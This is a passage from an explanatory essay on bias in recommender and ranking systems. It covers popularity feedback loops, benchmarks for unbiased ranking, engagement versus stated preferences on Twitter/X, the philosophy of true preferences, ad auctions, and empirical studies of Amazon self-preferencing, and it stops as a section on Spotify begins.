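In the earlier example of six job applicants, a ranking can be biased in one of these senses but not another. If the relevance predictions are accurate, sorting by relevance involves no statistical bias. The order still departs from the norm that similar applicants should get similar exposure, since the men are only slightly more relevant than the women but get far more exposure. Whether it also discriminates unfairly depends on whether such a small difference in relevance can justify such a large difference in exposure. The alternating lists satisfy equal exposure but depart from the relevance order. If instead the women's scores are too low because employers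 used to overlook women, the relevance order is statistically biased as well, and moving the women up corrects a mistake.

### How an untouched ranking favours someone

Mistakes of this kind can arise without discrimination by employers or anyone else. Suppose two songs are equally good, and a service puts the one with more plays at the top of a list. Each day 100 listeners open the list; 80 play the top song and 20 play the other. Song A starts with 51 plays and song B with 49.

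| | Plays of A | Plays of B | A's share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51 | 49 | 51.0% |
| After 1 day | 131 | 69 | 65.5% |
| After 10 days | 851 | 249 | 77.4% |
| After 100 days | 8,051 | 2,049 | 79.7% |

A lead of two plays, which could easily be luck, has given A almost four times as many plays as B. If B had started with the 51 plays, B would have won by the same margin.

This is a feedback loop in which the ranking affects what people play, their plays become data, and the data determine the next ranking. In *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) attribute to this loop much of the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. Even when a system personalises its lists, its model can learn that popular items are a safe choice. The loop can also harm users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*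 (2026) notes that groups a system serves badly can receive progressively worse recommendations.

A recommender can help obscure items and still widen the lead of popular ones. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite a large field test at a North American retailer in which recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less diverse. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which individuals explore more while total demand concentrates. Both can happen at once because many people may each discover the same products for the first time.

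Some songs are popular simply because they appeal to more people, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues call the resulting imbalance "natural bias". Popular items are also a sensible first guess for a new user the service knows nothing about. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that the feedback loop can bring a high-quality item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because of the system. In the example, nobody could tell from the totals after ten days that the songs are equally good.

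Researchers also disagree about when a focus on popular items amounts to bias. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* applies the term when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. On the first day, song A has 51% of the plays and gets 80% of the audience, so the bias is large. After 100 days, A has 79.7% of the plays and still gets 80% of the audience, so by this definition the bias has almost disappeared, even though song B's share of the audience hasn't changed.

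Klimashevskaia and colleagues prefer to define popularity bias by its consequences, so that it exists when the focus on popular items limits the value of the system or harms some of the parties. This definition covers B's case, but someone still has to decide which losses count as harm. Researchers who measure popularity bias often leave such judgements unstated, according to *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024).

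The choice of measure affects the remedy. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, sort existing measures into three types: how popular the recommended items are, how heavily recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how far a list's popularity differs from that of the user's own history. One measure of the third type is

popularity lift = (average popularity of the list − average popularity of the history) / average popularity of the history.

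If a listener's usual songs average 10,000 plays and the recommended ones average 15,000, the lift is +0.5. If a chart-hit fan's usual songs average 40,000 plays and the recommended ones average 30,000, the lift is −0.25. Making everyone's recommendations less popular would help the first listener but make the second one's list even less suitable. Schirmer and colleagues point out that averages can also mislead. Someone who plays only huge hits and very obscure songs could get a list of moderately popular ones with a lift of zero.

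### Offsetting one bias with another

Danks and London point out that a designer who can't remove a bias from the data, but knows what it is like, can add an opposite bias to the calculation. The two songs show how this works. Over the first ten days, A gets 800 new plays from the top place and B gets 200 from the second. The top place attracts 80% of listeners whatever song is there, and the second place attracts 20%. Dividing each song's plays by the share for its place gives

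A: 800 / 0.8 = 1,000, and B: 200 / 0.2 = 1,000.

The corrected figures are equal, as they should be. The formula counts each play of B four times as much as a play of A, and a musician who saw only the formula might complain about that. Without that weighting, the service would wrongly conclude that listeners like A better.

The correction works only if the service knows how much position affects plays. If position alone produced a 60–40 split, the same plays would give corrected counts of about 1,333 for A and 500 for B. Listeners would then prefer A, and the fourfold weight would overcorrect. The service can measure the effect of position by swapping the songs for a random group of listeners and seeing how many plays shift with the position.

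Danks and London also defend adding a statistical bias to satisfy a moral standard. In their example, an algorithm helps allocate healthcare in a population whose present state is morally objectionable. Its designers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the existing one. They would give up some accuracy for a moral aim, whereas the added bias in the song example makes the estimate more accurate. A music service that gives women artists extra weight could be doing either, depending on whether their original scores were too low.

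### The ranking an honest adviser would give

If the untouched order can be biased, a critic needs another benchmark for judging a ranking. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) propose the independent-advice benchmark, which is the ranking an adviser would give if they cared only about the user's interests. In a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), they reject the unfiltered catalogue as a benchmark because selecting and ordering are part of the service. An unfiltered catalogue would also have to appear in some order. Alphabetical order favours ABBA over ZZ Top, and newest-first favours artists who release songs often. A random order treats all songs alike, but with tens of millions of them, a listener would rarely reach one she likes.

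Franck and Peitz list fifteen other objectives that can draw a platform away from independent advice. The table gives an illustration of each.

| Group | Objective | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | Earning from other firms' sales | Favouring hotels that pay more commission |
| | Earning from the platform's own offers | Putting a shop's own brand first |
| | Extracting more from users | Showing dearer rooms to people who will pay more |
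| | Sponsored recommendation | Moving up a song because its label paid |
| | Creating space for advertising | Favouring videos with more ad breaks |
| | Learning preferences | Trying an unfamiliar genre on a listener |
| Future gain | Engagement and retention | Favouring a series that brings viewers back |
| | Shaping perceptions | Placing a dear hotel beside a dearer one |
| | Steering demand for operational reasons | Promoting goods from a nearby warehouse |
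| | Dependence on the platform's ecosystem | Favouring apps that tie users to its other products |
| | Preserving the platform's role as gateway | Demoting hotels that charge less on their own sites |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties | Spreading a campaign group's message |
| | Ideological and social influence | Promoting the owner's political views |
| | Welfare and public interest | Moving reliable health advice up |
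| | Platform integrity and safety | Demoting suspected scams |

One change in a ranking can serve several of these objectives. A shop that moves a product up may be collecting a fee, clearing stock or testing demand, and the new position looks the same in each case. Franck and Peitz warn in the companion paper that we can't tell what drives differences in prominence from the differences alone.

### Does the benchmark put the user first?

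The benchmark is based on the user's interests, but one can use it without believing that those interests should always come first. Franck and Peitz count rankings that serve public welfare and safety among the departures from it, and few people would object to demoting scams. Still, starting from the user's interests makes a musician's added exposure look like a deviation that needs explaining, while recommending a listener's favourite songs needs no explanation.

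A reason to begin with the user is that a recommendation looks like advice to her. She often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it suits her or because someone paid. A sales assistant who hides a commission misleads the customer in a similar way, even if the product is good.

A benchmark that counts several parties has to say how much each one matters. The companion paper shows this with a simple rule:

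score = β × (value to the user − price) + (1 − β) × (price − seller's cost),

where β (beta) is the weight on the user. Suppose headphones X are worth £100 to a shopper and cost £60, while headphones Y are worth £90 and cost £45. Each pair costs its seller £30. With all the weight on the shopper (β = 1), Y comes first, because it leaves her £45 better off and X only £40. With equal weights, X comes first. The price then cancels out, since every pound the shopper pays goes to the seller, and X is simply worth more. The order changes at β = 0.75. Each order is unbiased by one standard and biased by the other.

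Even the user's interests don't always determine a single ranking. An adviser might ask which product suits this shopper at today's prices, or which ranking rule would serve shoppers best once sellers had responded to it. Franck and Peitz warn that a practice can look beneficial by one of these comparisons and harmful by the other. In *The Limits of Recommender Systems*, Zhang (2026) models a market in which a platform announces how much its ranking will reward quality and low prices, and sellers then set their prices. Sellers as a group earn most under a rule that rewards quality alone, while buyers gain most at a point where sellers make no profit. An adviser who worked only for buyers would therefore have to consider how a ranking affects prices as well as which product suits each buyer.

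### Does the broader view empty the word?

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2021), in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, instead start from the interests of all the parties. Their example is an online shop that promotes seldom-sold products over popular ones that its model rates as more relevant to the customer. If only the user counts, this is a bias. But a shop with a large catalogue may have a legitimate interest in selling more of it, and they suggest including that interest explicitly in the system's objective. Designers can then weigh it against other interests instead of adding an "ad hoc" bias to a system supposedly built for the user alone.

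They and Franck and Peitz could agree that this shop ranks some products above others that suit the customer better, and that it does so to sell more of its stock. They would disagree only about the standard for judging bias.

The broader view also includes people the customer may never think about. Milano and colleagues give the example of a system that harms a wildlife reserve by repeatedly recommending a route through it. A ranking that sends some walkers elsewhere could count as biased by the walkers' standard and still be better for everyone taken together.

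The danger is that a platform could defend almost any ranking by adding an interest to its objective. In the earlier example, tracks A, B and C each come first at some value of λ, the weight on the provider. A platform that wanted C on top could choose λ = 0.6 and call the result unbiased. The formula doesn't determine whether 0.6 is a fair weight, so what counts as "legitimate" has to be judged on other grounds.

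An auditor with access to the scores could still show some kinds of bias without deciding what the right weights are. Track D was worse than B for both the user and the provider, so a platform that ranks D above B must be serving some interest it hasn't declared. A platform can also depart from weights it has published. Danks and London call the bare accusation of bias "uninformative", but it becomes informative once the critic names the standard and the size of the departure from it.

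### Deliberate bias

From here on, deliberate bias means an intended, systematic departure of a ranking from the order that predicted user preference alone would give. The baseline is the service's best prediction of that preference, not relevance scores that the platform has already adjusted to favour certain artists.

Putting song B first when the platform knows listeners prefer song A would be deliberate bias. Correcting the two songs' play counts is not, because it improves the prediction. Neither is the original feedback loop, since nobody intended it, although a platform that knows about the loop and leaves it alone is still choosing an outcome that benefits A.

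The term covers paid placement, but also demoting scams and varying a playlist for the listener's benefit. It therefore implies no criticism, just as calling a coin biased implies none. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against a separate neutral sense of "bias", and in ordinary speech the word does usually sound like an accusation. Kelly nevertheless argues that morality and rationality sometimes require people to be biased.

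Predicted preference is a convenient reference point because platforms already calculate it, so someone with access to their systems can measure how far a ranking departs from it. But ranking by predicted preference can differ from independent advice. A model may correctly predict that a compulsive gambler will click on a betting app, while an adviser who cared about the gambler would leave the app off the list.

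## Do clicks show what users want?

A ranking by predicted preference is only as good as the evidence behind it, and most platforms take that evidence from behaviour. A common problem is that people click on things they don't want, and a compulsive gambler's click on a betting app is an extreme case. Economists call what a person's choices suggest she wants her revealed preferences, while her stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked.

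Platforms rely on behaviour because they have far more data on it than they have survey answers. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that keeping users entertained is too vague an aim to determine which post should come next. Platforms therefore aim at things they can count. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for two minutes.

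A click reveals a user's preference only if she noticed the alternatives, clicked because she wanted the item rather than out of anger or by accident, and still wants it when she thinks about it. If earlier recommendations gave her the taste, it is also unclear how far her click shows that the system serves her well. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that researchers mostly skip these questions and treat behaviour as the truth about what users want.

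### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Suppose a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this example and models a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes, while the reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when impulse doesn't take over, whether to leave it. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

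Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

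While her interest lasts, she views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Impulse then holds her for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. This gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
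| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform showed a user increasingly moreish content, her sessions would triple in length, and then she would stop opening the app because, on reflection, she expected it to leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

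A long session can also leave the user much better off. If nothing is moreish (p = 0) but the content holds her interest for longer (q = 0.8), she again views five items, and her net benefit is 10. The platform records the same session length as it did when her benefit was 1.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her either. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, with v = 3 + 2p, her benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 4 at p = 0.75. Content that isn't moreish at all can still waste her time, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 1.5, she watches five items instead of two, and her benefit is 2.5 instead of 4.

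Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, engagement can mislead a platform in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the content that would serve the user best, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement serves her nearly as well as possible.

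This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish which real services resemble crisps and which resemble salad. It also makes the substantial assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones.

### What users said about their own timelines

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States and, for each, collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

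The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers typically vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
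| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological one. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less. Behaviour and stated preference therefore differed, but mostly on political tweets. The experiment does not support the broader claim that engagement ranking fills people's feeds with things they would rather not see.

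Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This list matched stated preferences better by design, but it also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and readers felt happier. Almost all of the political improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement ranking. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this one-sidedness.

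The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts. Civil posts from political opponents may have been too rare in the sample for anyone to choose them. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A later study of the same platform, since renamed X, helps to explain the political gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values (average correlation 0.30), but the ones the algorithm favoured among these tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch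 was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a slight match.

People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more like it, argue with those too, and train the system further. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop directly, and their records of personal engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, part of the problem is how the platform interprets replies, which it could correct without asking users anything.

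Stated preferences also have gaps. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of 698 users of a news recommender, the category a person clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. But of all the categories that were either among a person's stated interests or among those they read most, on average only 23% were both. People evidently read a good deal that they don't think to list, and a feed built only from their lists would leave it out.

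*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measures the mismatch in another way. Young adults engaged with posts in a mock feed and also divided a budget of coins among kinds of content to show how much of each they wanted. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. The budget makes people choose between kinds of content instead of approving of everything worthy, but the measure detects only one kind of inconsistency. It would miss someone who gives ten coins to foreign affairs and then scrolls past every report from abroad.

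### Which preferences should count?

When what users do conflicts with what they say they want, a platform needs a reason to follow one or the other. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding what would serve, for example, a woman who watches celebrity clips until two in the morning.

When a user keeps watching clips, her actual preference at each moment is for another clip. Her informed preference is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. She might lose interest if she learned that a clip was fabricated, or that watching one clip usually leads her to watch thirty.

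She may also have desires about her own desires, such as wanting the clips but wishing she didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these second-order desires famous in 1971 with the example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. A platform that respected her second-order preference would let her turn the clips off and would keep them off, however often she clicked on them.

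Wellbeing is a different kind of standard, because the lost sleep could harm the user even if she never minds it and would make the same choice with full information. Someone else may then have to decide what is good for her, which raises the problem of paternalism.

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) try to turn wellbeing into a rule for recommending places to visit. They define the net benefit of an outing as the enjoyment minus the cost of the journey, and propose two tests. The first allows a recommendation only if the probability that the net benefit is at least zero exceeds a set threshold. The second allows one only if the user is unlikely to lose much compared with the best alternative. If no place passes, the system recommends nothing and the user chooses for herself.

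Suppose a traveller would get 10 points of enjoyment from a famous restaurant across town, minus 7 for the journey, and 6 from a nearby café, minus 1 for the journey. The restaurant passes the first test with a net benefit of 3, but it may fail the second, because the café would have given her 5. An ordinary recommender that scored only enjoyment would send her to the restaurant. Uğurel and Yabe test their rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real evening would have gone without the recommendation. They still define benefit by the person's own tastes, so their definition doesn't settle what to do when those tastes conflict.

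### Is there a true preference underneath?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that people often have no consistent set of wants beneath their inconsistent behaviour. The ideas of informed and second-order preferences seem to imply that such a set exists. Some economists try to reconstruct it by stripping out errors, which the paper calls preference purification.

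One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who had first been given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

In their main case, a man called Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find his true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no known formula determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, so perfect reasoning may not settle the choice. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take the more prominent item, as Joe does, without making an error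 in reasoning.

A recommender controls prominence much as the cafeteria's manager does. If a user would choose whichever of a documentary and a comedy came first, she may have no prior preference between them for the ranking to match. There is then no single order of predicted preference for a deliberate bias to depart from, and the platform has to order the two on other grounds.

The argument also applies to the two-selves model. Infante and colleagues doubt that reflective thinking alone can produce a complete set of consistent preferences, because it probably evolved to support older, automatic processes, not to replace them. They accept, however, that a household has made a mistake by its own standards if confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for identical electricity. They also accept that a two-selves model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit.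 The objection is therefore weakest for the users Kleinberg and colleagues worry about most, those who keep trying to cut down and can't.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what matters to a person without assuming that he has a perfectly rational agent inside him. On his view, if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. In their answer, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe Joe looking at his waistline in a mirror and regretting the cake. But when he is hungry in the cafeteria and can't afford cake, he might equally regret having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self won't settle the matter, because his answer may depend on where he is at the time. Second-order preferences face the same difficulty. So do surveys, because someone filling in a questionnaire about her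 feed is more like Joe at the mirror than Joe choosing food in the cafeteria.

Another reply, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition requires no claim about how her mind works, including whether it contains a hidden reasoner. Suppose a user intends to be asleep by eleven, believes that this requires closing the app, and knows that she can close it, but intends to keep watching. She could resolve the conflict by giving up either the intention to keep watching or the intention to sleep by eleven. If both changes are equally small, the definition doesn't determine which one she should make.

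Neither side's case is complete, but a platform can draw a workable rule from both. If a user regrets the same habit on many occasions, in different moods, and acts to stop it, the platform has good evidence that her clicks don't show what she wants. It has no such evidence if her judgement changes with the setting, and in that case it should not present its own choice as her real wish. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could use a tidied-up set of preferences as a simplification, without claiming that anyone actually holds them. A platform could treat a score that mixes clicks with survey answers the same way.

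### Tastes the system has shaped

Besides being inconsistent, a user's tastes may come partly from the recommender itself. Milano and colleagues object that a system designed only to predict preferences ignores where those preferences come from and how easily they change.

In the feedback loop described earlier, two songs were equally good and only the data were skewed, so showing the songs in random positions would have exposed the error. Suppose instead that a listener could have come to love either jazz or folk. The service happens to play her mostly jazz, and after a year she really does prefer it. A random trial would now confirm that she prefers jazz, so the prediction is accurate and there is no statistical bias to correct.

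Judging a recommender by a user's present taste is circular, because the recommender helped shape that taste. If 90 of her last 100 plays were jazz, a system that always recommends jazz predicts 90% of them. If the service had started her on folk, a system that always recommends folk would have scored the same. Said and colleagues similarly object that standard tests reward a system for finding what users already found, not for finding something better. Statistical corrections can adjust for how often the old system showed each item, but they can't show how much a user would have liked an item she never saw.

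Using her earlier taste as the standard would rule out every recommendation that taught someone to enjoy something new, as a good teacher or a friend with a large record collection does. Her later approval is too easy a standard to meet, since a system that changed her taste would usually get it. A more demanding test is whether she would still approve after learning how and why the service chose what to play her. She might not if it chose jazz only because jazz was cheaper to license.

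Shaping also complicates the Twitter experiment. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm partly determines the chronological timeline too. The true effect of engagement ranking could therefore be larger than the measured one. But they also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation. Recommenders clearly affect what people encounter, but it is much less certain how deeply they change what people want. The two-selves model doesn't help answer that question, because it holds the user's preferences fixed.

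### What asking can repair

Asking users what they want works best as a check on behavioural data. In the two-selves model, a platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the example with p = 0.75, the user wanted two items and viewed five, and the difference of three measures how moreish the content is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimise this difference, since a user who never visits has no regrets. They also suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down.

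Large platforms already build surveys into their rankings. They ask a small sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers, and use its predictions to rank posts for everyone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven major platforms represented. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the participants agreed that many platforms use surveys this way and that doing so can improve user retention. Engagement still dominates rankings because survey answers are scarce. The European Commission has pressed platforms to give explicit signals more weight.

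Recent research tries to make better use of the few questionnaire answers available. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) aims to train a single ranking model on both plentiful behavioural data and rare questionnaire answers, so that the answers guide what the model learns from the behaviour. It assumes that the answers directly reflect "true satisfaction", which the example of Joe at the mirror gives us reason to doubt.

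Surveys can also reach people whose behaviour reveals little, such as those who read headlines but never click. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) explains that the team behind POPROX, a news recommender for research, values surveys for this reason. But very few users responded to the weekly surveys, even though the team kept them short. If those who respond differ from the rest, a model trained on their answers will serve the others badly.

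*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that surveys users about their values instead of asking about individual posts. The system then moves posts that express a user's top values up the feed, so a single survey can guide thousands of rankings. But it only reorders posts that X's own algorithm has already selected, so it can't restore posts that the engagement filter removed, even if they fit the user's values well.

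Surveying users cannot protect people outside the feed. The participants who kept tweets attacking their opponents had said they wanted such tweets, and the opponents had no say. A platform also doesn't have to act on what it learns. One that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it may keep a ranking that users say they dislike. The platform might lose little by listening to them, though. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

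## How far do real rankings favour the platform and its advertisers?

A platform that sells advertising earns money by showing users what advertisers want them to see. Advertisers' bids are the most open way for money to affect a ranking, but a shop can also move its own brand up the search results, and a streaming service can promote songs that cost it less. Researchers have found signs of such favouritism on Amazon and Spotify. The harm to users looks small where researchers have measured it, and one of the biases is the opposite of what critics feared.

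### How a bid becomes a position

Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising space by auction. An advertiser's bid is the most it will pay for a result such as a click. The highest bidder doesn't always win, because an ad that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing. A simple version of the auction multiplies the bid by the predicted click rate and adjusts for quality:

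score = bid × predicted click rate × quality factor.

Say two hotels want the top advertising place when a traveller searches for a room in Lisbon.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | £2.00 | £1.20 |
| Predicted click rate | 1% | 3% |
| Quality factor | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Score, in pence per showing | 2.00 | **3.24** |

Hotel B wins although it bid 80p less, because the traveller is three times as likely to click on its ad. Its lower quality factor, perhaps the result of a slow website, takes a tenth off its score, which isn't enough to change the result. In a common form of auction, the winner pays only what it needed to bid to keep its position. B would then pay about 74p per click, since 74p × 3% × 0.9 roughly equals A's score of 2.00p.

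Real auctions are more complicated. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors, including the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, and the context of the search, such as the person's location and device. Ads also have to reach a minimum score. In Google's example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. If the minimum is 40 to appear above the search results and 0 to appear at all, two ads appear at the top, two appear lower down, and three don't appear. Meta combines the bid with the probability that the ad achieves the advertiser's goal, and its *Bidding overview* calls the result an "effective bid".

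These auctions partly reflect users' preferences, because people click more on ads that suit them, but a high enough bid can still outweigh relevance. Hotel A could take the top place by bidding more than £3.24, even though the traveller is less likely to click on it. If the two hotels had equal quality factors, A would have to bid just over three times as much as B to make up for having a third of B's click rate.

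### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells everyday goods such as batteries and socks under its own brands, including Amazon Basics, alongside independent sellers' products. Economists call it self-preferencing if Amazon ranks its own brands above comparable products from other sellers. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, looked for it in real searches. In 2022, 184 frequent Amazon shoppers installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 searches and their 228,281 results.

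Within a given search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products on average. Amazon's products tended to be cheaper and to have more reviews, which explained part of this gap. Farronato and colleagues still found a gap of 3.8 places after allowing for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product's title matched the search. In the same comparison, sponsored products ranked 6.6 places higher than unsponsored ones. The advantage for Amazon's brands was therefore a bit more than half the advantage for sponsored products, and other versions of the calculation put it between 30% and 60%. A few places can matter a good deal, since shoppers saw only about half the products on a full page of results and stopped at the first page in 72% of searches. However, Amazon's brands made up only 1.3% of all results.

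The researchers couldn't see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product. Amazon's brands may have earned their rankings by appealing to shoppers in ways that price and ratings don't capture.

In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that bars a platform from favouring its own products. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) analysed 8.2 million listings from 100 common searches, repeated weekly on 22 national Amazon sites from mid-2023 to March 2024. Until the end of October, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products with similar visible characteristics. The advantage then dropped abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there, while the ranks of other major brands didn't change.

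Shoppers' preference for Amazon's batteries probably changes little in a week, so the drop almost certainly reflects a decision by Amazon. A company under scrutiny might also demote products that customers like, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier positions were undeserved. The European rule may not have been the only cause, since the drop also appeared outside Europe and the US Federal Trade Commission had sued Amazon that same September. Most of the change came from Amazon showing a different selection of its own products. An individual product fell by only about two places in a given search.

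Amazon reported to the European Commission in March 2024 that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and other companies'.

Waldfogel's gaps are much larger than those in the browser study, but the two aren't directly comparable because he collected about 150 results per search, compared with the shoppers' average of 76, and adjusted for fewer product characteristics.

### Do shoppers lose by it?

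Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, who also ran the browser study, tested how Amazon's brands affect shoppers by hiding them (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, 2025). In their experiment, 1,549 people in the United States completed shopping tasks in categories such as toilet paper, chargers and pain relievers. A browser extension removed Amazon's brands from one group's search results, removed an equal number of random products from another's, and left a control group's results unchanged. One in three participants received a product they had chosen, plus the rest of a $50 budget, which gave people a reason to choose carefully.

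Hiding the brands cut their share of choices from 9% to 2%. People who couldn't see them chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery options. The main difference was that these products had fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average instead of about 28,000. Participants didn't search more, and over the next eight weeks they didn't visit other shops' websites more either.

Farronato and colleagues then used these choices to model demand and estimated consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond the price they pay, at $3.22 per search. Removing Amazon's brands lowered it by 5.5%, while removing random products lowered it by 3.2%.

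In the new data, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than similar-looking products. When the researchers also used the model to account for hidden appeal, inferred from people's choices, about two places remained unexplained, so roughly half of the apparent favouritism reflected products that shoppers wanted. Moving every Amazon brand down by four places lowered consumer surplus by 0.33%, or about one cent per search, and moving them down by only the unexplained two places caused a similarly small loss. Some shoppers particularly like Amazon's brands, and a uniform demotion makes those products harder for them to find.

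An effect this small suggests that the favouritism matters little to people buying batteries in the short run. It is weak evidence about specialist cameras or designer handbags, where a good substitute is harder to find. Participants were frequent Amazon shoppers who used a desktop computer, and the model let prices change but kept the range of products fixed. If lower positions drive independent sellers out or discourage them from developing new products, shoppers could lose later, which the experiment couldn't detect. Consumer surplus also excludes the sellers' own losses. Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, a few days after the team submitted the paper, which discloses the appointment and states that the research predates it.

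### Spotify's playlists

Independent record labels suspected that Spotify favoured the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner. The suspicion was reasonable, since the majors together owned about 18% of Spotify in 2008 and still held about 6% in 2018. Other critics said that Spotify's playlists neglected women.

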